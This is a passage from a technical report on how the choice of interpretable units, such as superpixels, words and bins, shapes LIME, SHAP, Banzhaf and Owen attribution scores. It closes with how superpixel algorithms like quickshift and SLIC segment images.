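# Choosing the units of an explanation: superpixels, words, bins and other interpretable components

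## What the units of an explanation are

Many machine learning models can label a photograph, judge whether a review is positive or estimate a patient's risk, but give no reason for their answer. Researchers in explainable AI have developed methods that explain a prediction by giving each part of the input a score. A positive score means the part pushed the model towards its answer, and a negative score means it pushed the other way. Many of these methods treat the model as a black box. They change the input, run the model again and compare the outputs.

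Before the parts of an input can be scored, someone has to decide what they are. A part that receives one score as a whole is a unit of the explanation, or an interpretable component. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) shows the units for a photograph, a film review and a table row. A classifier labels the photograph as a gorilla. The units of the photograph are superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels of similar colour, and the explanation tints some of them green (for "gorilla") and some red (against). The units of the review are words. The table row describes a young woman who sailed on the Titanic. Its units are the entries in the row, and those for her sex and age most influence the model's estimate of her chance of survival.

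None of these lists is the only one possible. The sentence "The plot is not good but the acting is good" has ten words, but only seven distinct ones. An explainer that treats it as a bag of words, meaning the set of distinct words without their order, has seven units and gives "good" one score for both appearances. Another explainer could score all ten positions, or the two clauses. For the passenger, the unit could be her exact age or a range such as 18 to 25.

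### Model features and units

The units of an explanation need not be the quantities that the model computes with. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method that Knab and colleagues survey, started from this separation when Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. A classifier receives a colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels as 120,000 numbers, three for each pixel, and 120,000 scores would be too many for a person to read through. Text models often compute with word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that encode how a word is used. One model that Ribeiro and colleagues explained, a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, classified product reviews from the average embedding of their words. No number in that average belongs to a particular word, but an explainer can still score each word by deleting it, running the model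 on the shortened review and recording how the output changes.

Ribeiro and colleagues write $x \in \mathbb{R}^d$ for the input the model receives, a list of $d$ numbers, and $x' \in \{0,1\}^{d'}$ for its interpretable representation, which has one entry for each of the $d'$ units. An entry is 1 if the unit is present and 0 if it is absent. The original photograph or sentence is therefore represented by all ones, and every other pattern represents a version with some units missing.

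*Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) points out that the columns of a table often make sense to a reader already, but exact numbers make awkward units. If the unit is "70 g of sugar per 100 g", a product with no sugar and a product of pure sugar both count as "absent". People think in terms like "high sugar content", so explainers commonly divide a numeric column into bins, which are ranges of values treated as categories. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a row with the values 4 and 2. The bins are below 2, from 2 to 7, and above 7 for the first column, and below 0 and from 0 upwards for the second. The row becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, 1), with one entry for each bin. LIME then drops the bins that the row does not fall into, which leaves two units, "between 2 and 7" and "0 or more", both present.

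### From ones and zeros back to a real input

A model built for photographs cannot process a vector of ones and zeros, so the explainer needs a mapping that turns any such vector into an input the model accepts. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write this mapping as $h_x$. For a bag of words, a one keeps the word's original count and a zero sets it to zero. For an image, a one leaves the superpixel unchanged and a zero replaces it with something meant to represent absence, such as a flat grey or an average of nearby colours.

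| Input | What the model computes with | Units | Effect of a zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Colour values of pixels | Superpixels | A stand-in colour covers the patch |
| Sentence | Word counts or embeddings | Distinct words | The word disappears |
| Table row | Numbers and categories | Bins and categories | The value moves outside the bin or category |

The subscript in $h_x$ shows that the mapping is specific to one input, $x$. The mapping stores the photograph's pixels and the outlines of its patches, so $h_x(x')$ returns the photograph exactly even though the vector $x'$ holds far less information. The vector (1, 0, 1) means nothing without this mapping. Because each image has its own mapping, unit 7 in one image has no counterpart in the next, and superpixel scores cannot be averaged across images by position in the list.

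For images and text, each vector corresponds to exactly one input once the explainer has fixed what a zero does to the input. This isn't true of binned numbers, because a bin such as "between 2 and 7" could stand for 3.1 or 5.8. Sokol and colleagues trace part of the randomness in LIME's explanations of tables to this ambiguity. LIME resolves it by drawing a value from a normal distribution fitted to the data in the bin and clipped at the bin's edges.

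### How LIME computes its scores

Around a single input, LIME replaces the black box with a much simpler model, called the surrogate model, whose coefficients a person can read. The procedure has five steps.

1. Cut the input into $d'$ units and write it as a vector of ones.
2. Choose at random how many units to keep, then choose at random which ones. The result is a vector $z'$. Repeat this $N$ times; Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 samples in their simulated experiments.
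3. Turn each $z'$ into a real input $z$ with the mapping, run the model on it and record the output $f(z)$, for instance the probability of "gorilla".
4. Give each sample a weight according to how close it is to the original input.
5. Fit a linear model $g$ that predicts the recorded outputs from the ones and zeros. Its coefficients are the scores.

The fit minimises a weighted sum of squared errors:

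$$\mathcal{L}(g)=\sum_{k=1}^{N} w_k\,\bigl(f(z^{(k)})-g(z'^{(k)})\bigr)^2$$

Here $f$ is the black box, $g$ is the surrogate and $k$ is the sample number. Each sample is represented both as a real input, $z^{(k)}$, and as a vector of ones and zeros, $z'^{(k)}$. The bracket is the surrogate's error on one sample. The weight is $w_k=\exp(-D(x,z^{(k)})^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance from the original input $x$ and $\sigma$, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. A small loss means high local fidelity, so the surrogate reproduces the black box well near the original input but may not do so elsewhere.

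Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images. Knab and colleagues describe a version that instead uses the Euclidean distance between the binary vectors. In that version, $D^2$ is the number of units that are off, so a sample with three missing words gets the same weight whichever three they are.

A surrogate with hundreds of coefficients would be no easier to read than the model. LIME therefore minimises $\mathcal{L}(g)+\Omega(g)$, where $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. In the original version, the penalty is infinite if more than $K$ coefficients are nonzero. Finding the exact optimum is intractable, so LIME first selects $K$ units with Lasso, a form of regression that drives small coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

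Ribeiro and colleagues used $K = 10$ to explain the predictions of Google's Inception network for a photograph that included an acoustic guitar. The network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. The superpixels that counted towards "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. Each explanation took around ten minutes on the hardware of the time.

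"Why Should I Trust You?" also tests whether LIME finds the right units. The test used classifiers simple enough that the words behind each prediction, at most ten, were known in advance. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on two sets of reviews. This is good evidence for steps 2 to 5 but little evidence for step 1, because the classifiers themselves used a bag of words, so LIME's units matched their features exactly.

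Well-chosen units can help people see what a model relies on. In a further experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with the superpixels that influenced each prediction. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3. Snow fills whole regions of a picture, so a superpixel can capture it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the same method cannot explain a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro". The presence or absence of a patch does not correspond to the tint of the whole image, so more samples or a better fit would not help.

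### The Shapley value and SHAP

Game theorists have a different way of dividing an outcome among its contributors. The Shapley value, from 1953, treats a group of players who earn something together and pays each player the average of what that player adds. In an explanation the players are the units. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the units in the set $S$ are on and all others are off. With $M$ units in total, the score of unit $i$ is

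$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,M\}\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of units that does not contain $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of units in $S$. The difference on the right is the change in output when unit $i$ joins the set. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the units of $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore gives the average change in output from adding unit $i$, taken over every order in which the units can be added one at a time.

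Suppose a model rates how positive a text is, and gives 0.5 to an empty text, 0.4 to "not", 0.9 to "good" and 0.2 to "not good". Adding "not" to the empty text changes the output by −0.1, and adding it to "good" changes the output by −0.7, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.4. For "good", the two changes are +0.4 and −0.2, which average to +0.1. The two Shapley values add up to −0.3, the difference between the outputs for the full text and the empty one. If "not good" were a single unit, the explanation would contain only one score, −0.3.

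Lundberg and Lee connected this formula to LIME. Both methods, they observed, describe the output as a starting value plus one fixed amount for each unit that is present:

$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i$$

Lundberg and Lee then set three conditions. The amounts must add up to the model's actual output, a unit missing from the original input must score zero, and a unit's score must not fall when the model changes in a way that raises or preserves that unit's contribution. Only the Shapley values meet all three. The result holds for a given mapping $h_x$, so the theorem determines the scores once the units and their replacements are fixed, but gives no basis for choosing one list of units over another.

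SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is their family of methods for estimating these values. In code, the mapping is a function called a masker. The SHAP documentation page *Using a custom masker* gives a minimal example that multiplies a table row by a vector of ones and zeros, setting every absent feature to zero.

An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of units. That is 4,096 subsets for 12 units and more than a quadrillion for 50. Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026), in *MotionBench-XAI*, a benchmark for explanations of movement, heart and sound recordings, enumerate all subsets only up to 12 units. Beyond that, researchers sample. Kernel SHAP, the best-known estimator, runs LIME's regression without the complexity penalty and with a different weight for each sample:

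$$\pi_{x'}(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of units that are on. With ten units, a sample with one unit on or one unit off has a weight of 0.1, and a sample with five on has about 0.0014. LIME's weights favour samples close to the full input, whereas these favour nearly empty samples just as much. Lundberg and Lee call LIME's settings heuristic and show that they do not in general give the Shapley values.

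### Three choices behind every score

Every score of this kind depends on three decisions. The partition divides the input into units that do not overlap and together cover it. The removal rule determines what the model receives in place of a unit that is turned off. The scoring method, such as LIME's regression or the Shapley value, turns the model's recorded outputs into one number per unit.

Researchers have given the partition less attention than the other two. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) sorted 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they analyse (such as a predicted probability or the size of the error) and how they summarise the effect, but not by how they divide the input. Sokol and Flach complain that authors often reuse an existing representation without asking whether it suits the problem, even though it "defines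 the question" that the explanation answers. For example, in the row with the values 4 and 2, LIME's score for the first column compares "between 2 and 7" with everything outside that range, so different bin edges would change the comparison.

*A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) notes that the definition of an additive explanation allows grouping at any scale, such as whole images instead of pixels or words instead of the fragments that a language model processes. For pictures, *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) lists superpixels, regular patches, proposed objects and semantic masks as possible units. In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) use shapes that can lie inside one another, so their units do not form a partition. They keep the standard Shapley formula and argue that changing the units is enough to make a new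 explanation, because it changes the players.

Papillon and colleagues compared the effects of the partition, which groups the input into units, and the removal rule, which fills in missing units. In their walking data, one recording of 17 body joints can be divided into 4 units (windows of time), 17 (joints) or 68 (each joint in each window). Across their benchmark, the partition mattered more than the removal rule. Their data vary in both space and time, so this ranking may not hold for photographs or text, but it is a reason to examine the partition separately, as this report does.

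## Why splitting or merging units changes the scores

Suppose an image model outputs zero for a blank picture. Its output rises by 0.6 if region A is visible and by 0.9 if object B is wholly visible. If A and B are one unit each, their Shapley values are 0.6 and 0.9, and B ranks first. If the border between two superpixels runs through B, neither half of B has any effect without the other. When the explainer adds the units one at a time, whichever half comes second completes the object and raises the output by 0.9. Each half comes second in 50% of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 0.45. A still has 0.6 and now ranks first, although the model and the picture are the same.

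A cut into three parts lowers each part's Shapley value to 0.30. The Banzhaf value falls further. It is a unit's average effect over all subsets of the other units, with equal weight for every subset:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{M-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,M\}\setminus\{i\}}\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Each third of B changes the output only if the other two thirds are present. That is true of one subset in four, so each third has a Banzhaf value of 0.9/4 = 0.225. A simpler method, called leave-one-out or occlusion, turns off one unit at a time and records how far the output falls. Hiding any part of B lowers the output by the full 0.9, so every part scores 0.9 however many parts there are.

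| Number of parts in B | Shapley value of each part | Banzhaf value of each part | Leave-one-out score of each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.225 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.0018 | 0.90 |

A scores 0.6 in every row with every method. Only leave-one-out scores each part of B higher than A, but when B is split into three parts, their leave-one-out scores add up to 2.7, although B as a whole is worth 0.9. The Shapley values of the three parts add up to exactly 0.9, and their Banzhaf values add up to 0.675.

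The ranking can flip even if B is not all-or-nothing. If each half of B added 0.45 on its own, each half would score 0.45 by all three methods, and A would still rank above both. A reader could then recover B's score by adding the two halves' scores. This is harder when there are joint effects, which appear only when several units are present together.

### How each method divides a joint effect

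Casajus and Takeng (2024), in *Second-order productivity, second-order payoffs, and the Banzhaf value*, use a standard result from game theory that separates the joint effects from the rest:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S,\;T\neq\emptyset}\lambda_T$$

Here $v$ is the change in output relative to a blank input. The Harsanyi dividend $\lambda_T$ is the part of the output that appears only when all the units in $T$ are present. For a single unit, it is the effect of that unit alone. For a pair, it is the pair's effect minus the two units' separate effects. In the earlier "not good" example, the pair's dividend is −0.3 − (−0.1 + 0.4) = −0.6.

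The methods differ in how much of each joint effect they give to each of the $t$ units that produce it. The Shapley value gives each unit $\lambda_T/t$, and the Banzhaf value gives each $\lambda_T/2^{t-1}$. Leave-one-out gives each unit the full $\lambda_T$, because turning off any of them removes the whole effect. A unit's score is the sum of its shares over all the sets it belongs to. For "not", the Shapley value is −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4, as before. Cutting B into $p$ parts turns its effect into a joint effect of those parts, so $t$ rises from 1 to $p$ and the Shapley and Banzhaf shares shrink.

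Some models need only one part of an object. For example, a classifier might recognise a zebra from any patch of its stripes. The next table compares this case with the one where the model needs every part, for an effect of size 1.

| Method | Score of each part if all $p$ are needed | Score of each part if any one suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | $1/p$ | $1/p$ |
| Banzhaf value | $1/2^{p-1}$ | $1/2^{p-1}$ |
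| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 (or 1 if $p=1$) |

When an object is split into two or more parts and any one of them is enough to trigger the model, leave-one-out gives every part a score of zero, because the remaining parts still trigger the model. The explanation then leaves out an object that decides the prediction. Shapley and Banzhaf values avoid this, but they give the parts the same scores whether the model needs all of them or just one. A part changes the output only when all the others are on in the first case, and only when they are all off in the second. Both methods give these two situations equal weight, so a low score could come from either case.

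### When a superpixel border crosses an object

In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) derived the values that LIME's scores approach as the number of samples grows. They studied LIME's default implementation for images, which decides with a separate coin flip whether to keep each superpixel, instead of first drawing how many to keep. One of their test models outputs 1 if every pixel of a given shape is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise, so it responds only to a complete object, like the model that needs all of B.

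If the shape lies inside one superpixel and black replaces the hidden patches, that superpixel scores 1 and all others score 0. If the shape is spread over $p$ superpixels, each of them scores about $1/2^{p-1}$ if the kernel is wide. Garreau and Mardaoui checked the prediction on a handwritten digit by running LIME five times with 1,000 samples and its default kernel width. The scores matched closely.

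The score halves when the shape is split between two superpixels, however small one of the pieces is. If a single pixel of B falls in a superpixel that otherwise shows background, that superpixel gets 0.45, as much as the one with the rest of B, and the explanation highlights a patch of background as strongly as the object. The Shapley value also splits the 0.9 equally here, since the model requires both pieces.

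The score $1/2^{p-1}$ is also the Banzhaf entry in the table above. This is no coincidence, as another of Garreau and Mardaoui's formulas shows. Let $z_j$ be 1 if superpixel $j$ is on and 0 if it is off. As the kernel width grows, the score of superpixel $j$ approaches

$$2\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)]\bigr)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the random samples. The coin flip turns $j$ on in half of them, so $\mathbb{E}[f(x)]$ lies midway between the average output with $j$ on and the average with $j$ off. Substituting this gives

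$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid z_j=0]$$

Coin flips also decide whether each of the other $M-1$ superpixels is included, so every subset of them has the same probability, $1/2^{M-1}$. The expression is therefore the effect of adding $j$, averaged equally over these subsets, which is the definition of the Banzhaf value. Covert and colleagues reach the same result from the regression by showing that the Banzhaf values, with a suitable intercept, minimise the squared error when all subsets have equal weight.

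This holds approximately even when the kernel is not extremely wide. With dozens of coin flips, almost every sample has about half its superpixels on, so the samples get similar weights. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) compares the two methods numerically for 10 to 25 units and finds almost no difference at the kernel widths it takes as LIME's defaults. For very narrow kernels, the same calculations show LIME approaching leave-one-out, although the paper does not prove that limit. The kernel width therefore affects how LIME's scores change when a unit is split. With B in three parts, each part scores 0.225 at one extreme of kernel width and 0.9 at the other. A scores 0.6, so a user could reverse the ranking by changing the kernel width alone.

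Dividing the input into more units also makes the scores harder to estimate. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's scores come close to their limits, with high probability, if the number of samples exceeds a bound that grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels. Doubling the number of superpixels raises the bound at least 128-fold. The bound also contains the factor $e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $\nu$ is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, this factor alone exceeds $10^{27}$, which makes the bound far too large to guide practice. In the test on the digit, 1,000 samples were enough.

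If B in the worked example is split into ten parts, all ten are on in an average of one in 1,024 random samples, so LIME's default of 1,000 samples would include about one picture in which B had any effect. Each part's true score would be 0.0018, and random variation between runs could easily be larger than that.

### Linear models and integrated gradients

A cut loses nothing if the model is linear, meaning that it multiplies each pixel value $x_u$ by a fixed coefficient $a_u$ and adds up the results. Garreau and Mardaoui show that LIME's score for a superpixel $J$ is then

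$$\sum_{u\in J}a_u\,(x_u-r_u)$$

where $r_u$ is the value that replaces pixel $u$ when the superpixel is off. This holds for any kernel width. If a border moves, each pixel takes its contribution to its new superpixel, and the total stays the same. The ranking can still change, because a large patch collects contributions from more pixels than a small one.

The total stays fixed only if the replacement values stay fixed. By default, LIME replaces a superpixel with its mean colour, which changes when the superpixel's border moves. Under the same formula, a region with large coefficients can score zero if its pixels already match their replacement values. In one of Garreau and Mardaoui's tests, the coefficients were largest in the lower right corner of the picture, but the superpixel there was already black, so replacing it with black changed nothing.

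A linear approximation of a neural network might predict its LIME scores, even though the network itself is not linear. Garreau and Mardaoui built one by averaging the network's gradient (its sensitivity to each pixel) along a straight path between the replacement image and the original. For this approximation, the formula for linear models gives a region's score as the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients, an established explanation method that scores pixels one by one. If LIME's scores were close to these sums, an explainer could score the pixels once and add up their scores for any choice of regions.

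To test this, Garreau and Mardaoui compared the five superpixels that scored highest under LIME with the five that scored highest under summed integrated gradients. They used 1,000 images from each of two collections and measured agreement as the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on either. On small pictures, agreement was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with 12 layers. On larger photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, compared with about 0.05 for a random choice. An agreement of 0.35 means that the two lists share two or three of their five superpixels.

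The scores differed more than the lists did. Summed pixel scores are therefore a good guide for a shallow network but only a rough one for the networks people usually want to explain. Joint effects between pixels probably explain some of the gap, although random variation in LIME's scores would also lower the agreement. The approximation fails completely for a random forest, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

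### Merging changes the scores of other units

Suppose that a model outputs 1 only if three units are all visible, and 0 otherwise. Each unit has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the explainer merges two of them, the two resulting units each score 1/2. The third unit's score rises from 1/3 to 1/2 even though the unit itself is unchanged, and the merged pair's total falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

The same thing can happen in voting when parties merge into blocs. According to *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009), if a decision needs the consent of all $n$ players and $k$ of them merge, the bloc receives $1/(n-k+1)$ of the power. If nine of ten players merge, their combined share falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the remaining player's rises from 0.1 to 0.5. A coarser segmentation could shift the scores in the same way if it merged nine of the ten superpixels covering an object.

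Merging two units can change the scores of other units that share a joint effect with both. If the effect needs $s$ other units, it involves $s+2$ units before the merger and $s+1$ after it. By the formula for joint effects, the Shapley share of each of the others then goes from $\lambda_T/(s+2)$ to $\lambda_T/(s+1)$, so their scores rise if the effect is positive and fall if it is negative. The shares from effects that need only one of the merged units stay the same. In the worked example, A shares no joint effect with the parts of B, so it scored 0.6 throughout.

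*Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) gives formulas for two ways to score a group. The Merge Shapley value treats the group as one unit among the remaining individual units. The Union Shapley value counts $\lambda_T/t$ once for every joint effect that involves at least one member of the group. For two of the three needed units, the Merge value is 1/2 and the Union value is 1/3, while the members' own Shapley values add up to 2/3.

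### Scores that add up when two units merge

An advantage of the Banzhaf value is that when units $i$ and $j$ merge, the new unit's score is exactly $\beta_i+\beta_j$. Game theorists call this property 2-efficiency, and it follows from how the value divides joint effects. If an effect $\lambda_T$ involves $i$, $j$ and $s$ other units, then $i$ and $j$ each receive $\lambda_T/2^{s+1}$ before the merger, for a total of $\lambda_T/2^{s}$. After the merger, the effect involves $s+1$ units, and the merged unit receives the same $\lambda_T/2^{s}$.

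The property goes back to Lehrer's *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (1988). As Casajus and Takeng restate Lehrer's theorem, the Banzhaf value is the only score that has this property and handles two-unit cases in the standard way, giving each unit its own effect plus half of the joint effect.

This additivity holds only for one merger of two units at a time. When B is split into three parts, each part has a Banzhaf value of 0.225. Merging two of them gives a unit with a value of 0.45, which is their sum, but it also raises the third part from 0.225 to 0.45. Merging that part too gives 0.9, whereas the three original scores add up to 0.675. With ten parts, the scores add up to 0.018, although B as one unit still has a value of 0.9. Under LIME's default settings, fine superpixels can therefore make an object almost disappear from the explanation when the model needs the whole object.

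Banzhaf values also do not generally add up to the model's output, as *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such scores, explains. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) describes the trade-off among probabilistic values, which are weighted averages of a unit's effects when added to subsets of the other units. Of these, only the Shapley value always adds up to the total, and only the Banzhaf value always gives two merged units the sum of their separate scores, so no probabilistic value does both. Rescaling the Banzhaf values to match the total does not help. If the output requires all three units, each would get 1/3 after rescaling, but merging two of them would give the merged unit 1/2 instead of 2/3, just as with the Shapley value.

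### The Owen value for nested groups

An explainer can also keep a coarse and a fine level at once. The Owen value shares the output among groups of units and then shares each group's part among its members. Suppose there are $m$ groups and unit $i$ belongs to group $G_j$, which has $t_j$ members. In the notation of Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, slightly adapted, its score is

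$$\Omega_i=\sum_{H\subseteq\{1,\dots,m\}\setminus\{j\}}\;\sum_{S\subseteq G_j\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{m\binom{m-1}{|H|}}\cdot\frac{1}{t_j\binom{t_j-1}{|S|}}\,\bigl(v(Q_H\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(Q_H\cup S)\bigr)$$

where $Q_H$ contains all the units of the groups in $H$. Both fractions are Shapley weights, one for the groups and one for the units inside $G_j$. Members of the unit's own group can be present in any combination, but every other group is either wholly present or wholly absent. This saves work. Rashid and colleagues give an example with six units in the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}. The score of unit 1 requires 8 comparisons instead of the 32 that the ordinary Shapley value needs.

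For any fixed set of other groups, the inner Shapley shares add up to the effect of adding the whole of $G_j$, so the Owen values of a group's members always add up to the Shapley value the group would have as a single unit. If the three parts of B form a group, each part scores 0.30 and the group scores 0.90. A reader can then see that B matters more than A, even though no single part of B scores higher than A.

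This result depends on drawing the groups well. Suppose that two parts of B share a group with A while the third part forms its own group. The third part then has an Owen value of 0.45 and the other two have 0.225 each, although the model needs all three equally. The same problem arises in SHAP's Partition Explainer, a common tool that applies the Owen formula to images by repeatedly cutting rectangles in half. The groups form a binary tree, which at some fork has to separate one of the three parts from the other two, and the scores become 0.45, 0.225 and 0.225. Rashid and colleagues instead build the tree by merging neighbouring regions of similar colour, which should keep objects together for longer, but three equally necessary parts would still get unequal scores.

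Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, agree that the Owen value's usefulness "critically depends on how feature groups are defined". Their other argument for scoring pixels in groups is less convincing. If $p$ neighbouring pixels can stand in for one another, each has a Shapley value of $1/p$, but they argue that each would get about zero because the Shapley value gives zero to a unit without effect. That rule applies only to a unit that changes nothing in any combination, and the last visible pixel of such a region does change the output. Leave-one-out, by contrast, does give every pixel in the region zero. Their practical concern is still reasonable, because $1/p$ is tiny for a region of thousands of pixels.

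### When group scores equal the sum of their parts

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, looked for conditions under which the level of grouping makes no difference. They treat each group as a single player, calculate its Shapley value and compare this with the sum of its members' individual Shapley values. They prove that the two are equal for every group if two conditions hold:

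- The model is a sum of separate functions, each using the features of only one group.
- Features in different groups are statistically independent.

Independence matters because Jullum and colleagues average the model's output over the likely values of the missing features, given the known ones, so a feature can affect the score by carrying information about another. If a fixed value such as black replaces the missing features instead, the first condition is enough. Jullum and colleagues note that both conditions are "rarely met" in practice, and that the two calculations can still agree without them.

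When the replacement is fixed, the formula for joint effects gives a more precise answer. Suppose an effect involves $t$ units from $g$ groups, $k$ of them from the group in question. The members' individual Shapley shares add up to $k\lambda_T/t$, while the group as a single player receives $\lambda_T/g$. These are equal whenever the effect involves the same number of units from each group. For example, they agree for an effect that joins one unit from each of two groups, but differ if it joins two units from one group and one from the other.

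Jullum and colleagues' simulations mostly fit this account. They used ten features in three or five groups, with correlations from 0 to 0.9. In linear regression models, strong correlation widened the gap between the two calculations, but adding products of two features from different groups did not. With a nonlinear model, they report a large gap even for uncorrelated features. But every term in that model involves at most two features, so exact calculations should have agreed in that case. The gap more likely comes from sampling error, since they estimated each average from 1,000 random draws.

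Jullum and colleagues see no gold standard for forming groups, and suggest that explaining the same prediction with several groupings can be informative.

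## How superpixel algorithms cut an image

Scoring every pixel of a 224 by 224 photograph separately would give LIME 50,176 unknown scores, about fifty for each of the 1,000 samples it takes by default. Most of the scores would also be close to zero, because covering one pixel rarely changes a model's output. VisuaLIME's *Image Segmentation*, a guide to another implementation of LIME, adds that people think about pictures in terms of shapes, areas and objects, not pixels.

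Superpixels are a compromise between pixels and objects. Walther, Giraud and Clément (2025) write in *Superpixel Anything* that superpixels should be roughly equal in size, easy to identify and aligned with the objects in the image. An object usually consists of several superpixels, and its outline should follow their borders so that no superpixel contains parts of two objects.

Four common algorithms use different methods to achieve this aim, and all are available in the Python library scikit-image. LIME uses quickshift by default but lets users supply another segmentation function.

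### Quickshift

Quickshift treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, two for its position and three for its colour. The colours are in Lab, a colour space in which distances roughly match how different two colours look. Garreau (2022), in *How to scale hyperparameters for quickshift image segmentation*, describes how scikit-image's version works:

1. Multiply the colour coordinates by a number called the ratio.
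2. Compute a density for each pixel $i$, which is high if many nearby pixels have a similar colour: $P_i=\sum_j \exp(-d_{ij}^2/2k_s^2)$. Here $d_{ij}$ is the five-dimensional distance between pixels $i$ and $j$, and $k_s$ is the kernel size. The sum covers a square window that extends $3k_s$ pixels from $i$ in each direction.
3. Link each pixel to the nearest pixel in its window that has a higher density.
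4. Remove every link longer than the maximum distance. Each group of pixels that remain connected is a superpixel.

LIME's public code sets the kernel size to 4, the maximum distance to 200 and the ratio to 0.2. (This kernel size is unrelated to the kernel width in LIME's sample weights.) With these settings, the window extends 12 pixels in each direction, and its corners are 17 pixels from the centre. The ratio shrinks colour differences to a fifth, so even with the largest possible difference, every link is far shorter than 200. The maximum distance therefore never removes a link, and the kernel size largely determines the number of superpixels.

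Garreau calculated that number for an area of uniform colour, where slight noise from the camera's sensor determines which pixel has the highest density. Every pixel in a window is about equally likely to be the peak, and each peak produces one superpixel. LIME's window is 25 by 25 pixels, so a flat area gets about one superpixel for every 625 pixels. A clear sky of 250 by 250 pixels would break into about 100 pieces. The proof covers a simplified version of quickshift that ignores colour when it measures the length of a link. This simplification makes little difference in flat areas if the maximum distance is large.

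A larger kernel size gives fewer and larger superpixels. A larger maximum distance also gives fewer superpixels, until it exceeds the longest link the window allows. In Garreau's tests on three collections of photographs with no maximum distance, changing the kernel size by a factor of two changed the count by a factor of about four, as the theory predicts. The prediction was much less accurate with scikit-image's defaults, a kernel size of 5 and a maximum distance of 10. Changing both by a factor of two changed the count by a factor of between 6 and 16.

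The number of superpixels also depends on the photograph's resolution. In one of Garreau's examples, quickshift found 20 superpixels in a reduced copy of a picture and 87 in the full-size original. Doubling the kernel size for the original lowered the count to 19. Small images yield too few superpixels, because a 32-by-32-pixel picture has room for fewer than two of LIME's windows. *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that important and unimportant features easily merge at low resolution and recommends a smaller kernel size.

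Quickshift follows sharp borders well. A pixel beside a border has fewer similar neighbours than one further away, so density rises with distance from the border on both sides. The links therefore point away from the border and rarely cross it. Garreau proves this for kernel sizes of at least 5, provided that the colours on the two sides, once multiplied by the ratio, differ by at least three times the kernel size. If the same condition applied to LIME's kernel size of 4, the original colours would have to differ by 60 units, in a space where black and white are 100 apart. Quickshift may still find fainter borders, but the theorem does not guarantee it. In one photograph from *An Adversarial Approach*, part of a castle wall merged with a sky of similar colour.

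Raising the ratio gives colour more weight relative to position. In another castle photograph from the same paper, ratios of 0.2 and 0.8 gave similar numbers of superpixels (73 and 81), but the lower ratio kept more details separate from the background.

Quickshift adds a little random noise to the densities to break ties, and LIME picks a new random seed for each explanation unless the user fixes one. The noise should matter little for most photographs. But in a drawing with a uniform background, many densities are equal, so where the borders fall there depends only on the seed.

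### SLIC

Users cannot set the number of superpixels in quickshift, but SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) takes a target number $k$, along with a compactness setting $m$. SLIC adapts k-means, a standard method that groups points around movable centres.

SLIC first places $k$ centres on a regular grid, spaced $S=\sqrt{n/k}$ apart for an image of $n$ pixels. It then moves each centre to a nearby spot where the colour changes least, so that no centre starts on an edge, as *FuSS* (2022) explains. Next, it assigns each pixel to the closest centre, moves every centre to the average position and colour of its pixels, and repeats. To save time, it compares each centre only with pixels in a surrounding square of $2S$ by $2S$. Finally, it merges stray fragments into neighbouring regions.

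The distance from a pixel to a centre combines colour and position:

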